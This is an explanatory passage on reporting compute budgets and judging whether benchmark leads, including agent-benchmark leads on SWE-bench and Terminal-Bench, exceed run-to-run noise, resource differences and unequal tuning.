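> Methods A and B each ran ten times on 40 datasets, with different random seeds. Each run had a limit of 60 minutes of wall-clock time, including the final fit. The average run took 57 minutes with A and 42 minutes with B, and the longest took 61 minutes with each. All runs used four identical nodes with 32 cores and 256 GB of memory. Each node handled eight runs at a time, and each run had four physical cores to itself, 16 GB of guaranteed memory and a hard limit of 24 GB. The repository lists the processor model, the software versions and the digest of the container image. Both methods received the time limit as a setting, and the harness killed any run, with all its processes, after 61 minutes. Six of A's 400 runs and 14 of B's failed, 15 for lack of memory and five for lack of time. Each failed run received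 the score of a constant predictor. Three other runs stopped when a node crashed, and the harness repeated them. For each dataset and repetition, both methods ran on the same node in random order, and the results file lists the node for every run. Each method had 20 tuning trials on five other datasets, which took 380 core-hours for A and 280 for B. With a 60-minute limit, A averaged 83.1% and B 85.1% (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.6 to 3.4 points). With a 15-minute limit, A averaged 81.9% and B 79.0%. The project used 4,560 core-hours in total, including 500 for a first attempt that the team discarded.

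B took about a quarter less time than A in the 60-minute test, so extra running time can't explain B's lead. A is the better choice for someone who has only 15 minutes.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist, which includes a question about compute. Authors should state the type of processor, the memory and the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the project needed more compute than the paper reports, for example for failed experiments. But answering "no" to the compute question is generally not grounds for rejection.

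A "yes" to the compute question doesn't guarantee much information either, and it can be less useful than a "no" to someone planning a replication. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) answers "yes" but says it doesn't report execution times, although the question asks for them. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) answers "no" because the local cluster kept no record, but adds that a modern GPU can repeat the experiments in under 24 hours.

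*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports its compute budget in full, including the GPU type, the processor and memory allocations, and the training times. It lists about 1,231 GPU-hours for its 54 main configurations and roughly 340 more for additional experiments and checks. A reader who budgeted only for the main configurations would underestimate the total by more than a fifth.

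ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, asks more about tuning and repeats. Authors should report the compute for all experiments, not just the final runs, and describe the search for settings even where it failed. They must also state whether a score is a single run, an average or a maximum. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, completed checklists have appeared alongside accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) warns that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

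Neither NeurIPS nor ACL Rolling Review asks what the hard limit was, how it was enforced or how runs were assigned to nodes. Their questions suit research papers in general, so a benchmark organiser has to report more than they require.

### How often papers comply

Hardware reporting has become more common but is still far from universal. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. The share that gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

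Some of the other 51% of papers may not have used GPUs at all, so they did not necessarily break the rules. A paper that reports only "eight A100s" leaves out part of its budget, because the GPUs could have run for an hour or a month.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates in papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, the large models that people adapt for many tasks. Only 16.5% gave the number of GPUs and 12.9% the inference time. These figures are probably too low, because a language model searched the papers for these details and missed many of them. In a sample of 312 papers, human readers found the number of GPUs in 172 and the language model in 116. If it missed the same share across all the papers, the true figure for the number of GPUs would be nearer 25%.

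Hao and colleagues' survey of authors shows that published GPU counts often differ from the number used, which better extraction wouldn't fix. For 140 papers, they could compare the published count with the number the first author gave them. In 65 cases (46%) the author had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, and in 21 cases fewer. Respondents explained that they had left some experiments out of the paper, or had used several clusters and described only the main one. The survey team also found higher reporting rates at conferences that enforce disclosure, which suggests that rules help, though those conferences may differ in other ways.

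The evidence for agent benchmarks is thinner. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four older language-model benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or gave a digest for its environment. This was a pilot by a single auditor, who sometimes had only a paper's abstract and its code repository. The original SWE-bench paper also scored 0 on scaffold description, although it tested models without a scaffold. The absence of any cost figures is more informative than the averages.

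### Is a 2-point lead larger than the noise?

Suppose a leaderboard shows agent A solving 66% of 500 tasks and agent B solving 64%. A's lead could be luck, because an agent's score varies from run to run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. They ran each of the 12 combinations on all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

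Runs still varied even at temperature 0, the "deterministic" setting. In one example, two runs on the same task began with the same 93 tokens. One then wrote "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. The first made its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of repeats, so the standard deviation, which was typically 1.5 points, is a better measure of spread. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so two equally good agents would differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time.

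More repeats reduce this uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

passes through the benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between passes. Bjarnason and colleagues give these numbers:

| Standard deviation | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
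|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest) | 8 passes | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points (median) | 36 passes | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points (highest) | 51 passes | 13 | 3 |

The smallest numbers hold only if the standard deviation is already known, since it can't be estimated from a single pass. Nine passes for each of two agents, at several hundred dollars per pass, would cost several thousand dollars. That is a lot for a university group, but not for a company that uses the score to advertise a model.

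Repeating the same 500 tasks doesn't show whether the lead would hold on other tasks, but results for each task can help. Suppose A alone solves 35 tasks, B alone solves 25, and they agree on the rest. If each of those 60 tasks had been equally likely to go either way, one agent or the other would lead by at least ten tasks about a quarter of the time, so A's lead is weak evidence that it is better.

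A lead can also pass every significance test and still come from an unfair comparison, because these tests can't distinguish a better method from one that consistently gets more time. Orcetra's original lead over FLAML had a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁵ of arising by chance, but it came largely from the faulty protocol.

### Did both agents have the same resources?

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks until readers know that the set-ups match. In its headroom experiment, moderate changes to the resource limits moved the score by almost 2 points. This effect adds to the 1 to 2 points that ordinary confidence intervals span. A 2-point lead could therefore be due entirely to one agent having a larger machine or running at a quieter time of day.

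The 3-point threshold is too low for scores from a single pass. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two equally good agents with identical resources would differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. Larger differences in resources can produce much larger gaps. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to another, Terminus 2, lowered its Terminal-Bench score by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so Terminus 2 scored lower mostly because it was slower and ran out of time.

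Readers should also check that both scores come from the same version of the benchmark. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used three-part version numbers that show what to do with old results:

| Number that increases | Typical change | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | New tasks, different instructions or tools, different resource limits | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Corrections to the program that checks answers | Grade the saved answers again |
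| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, or fixes to an unreliable reference solution | Keep them |

A change of resources requires new runs because you can't tell from the saved answers what an agent would have done with more memory or time. This is why the organisers called the release 4.0 and not 3.1. They had recalibrated the limits, removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others.

Earlier versions didn't follow this rule. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and corrected them in version 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). Comparing one agent's score on version 2.0 with another's on 2.1 could therefore show a large false lead, though rankings within each version were fairly reliable.

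Two scores on the same version of a benchmark may come from runs with different resources, because developers can set their own limits, as the Laguna models' developers did. Readers therefore need the actual limits for each score.

### Did both agents get the same tuning?

If agent A's developers also ran the comparison, they probably spent more time tuning A than B. For conventional methods, the budget statement should give the number of tuning trials for each method, and plotting the expected best score against the number of trials shows whether the lead depends on it. Tuning an agent also includes rewriting its instructions and changing its tools.

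One neglected setting can change a model's score enough to erase a 2-point lead. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same scaffold. Setting every model to temperature 0 for consistency would have lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both of its temperature settings (63.5% and 63.8%), so using one temperature for all models can change their ranking.

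Choosing the best of several attempts creates a lead even when the tuning achieves nothing. Suppose A's developers write seven equally good versions of its instructions, run each one once and publish the highest score. If the standard deviation between passes is 1.5 points, that score will be about 2 points above A's true average. This variation is different in every pass, so it doesn't cancel out as the shared luck in Zhang and Zhao's test sets does. The developers can avoid the problem by choosing the instructions on other tasks and then running the chosen version again.

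If a report leaves these questions unanswered, a buyer can reasonably treat A and B as tied and choose the cheaper one. The buyer would learn more from testing both on a sample of their own tasks, with the time and memory available in actual use, than from the leaderboard.
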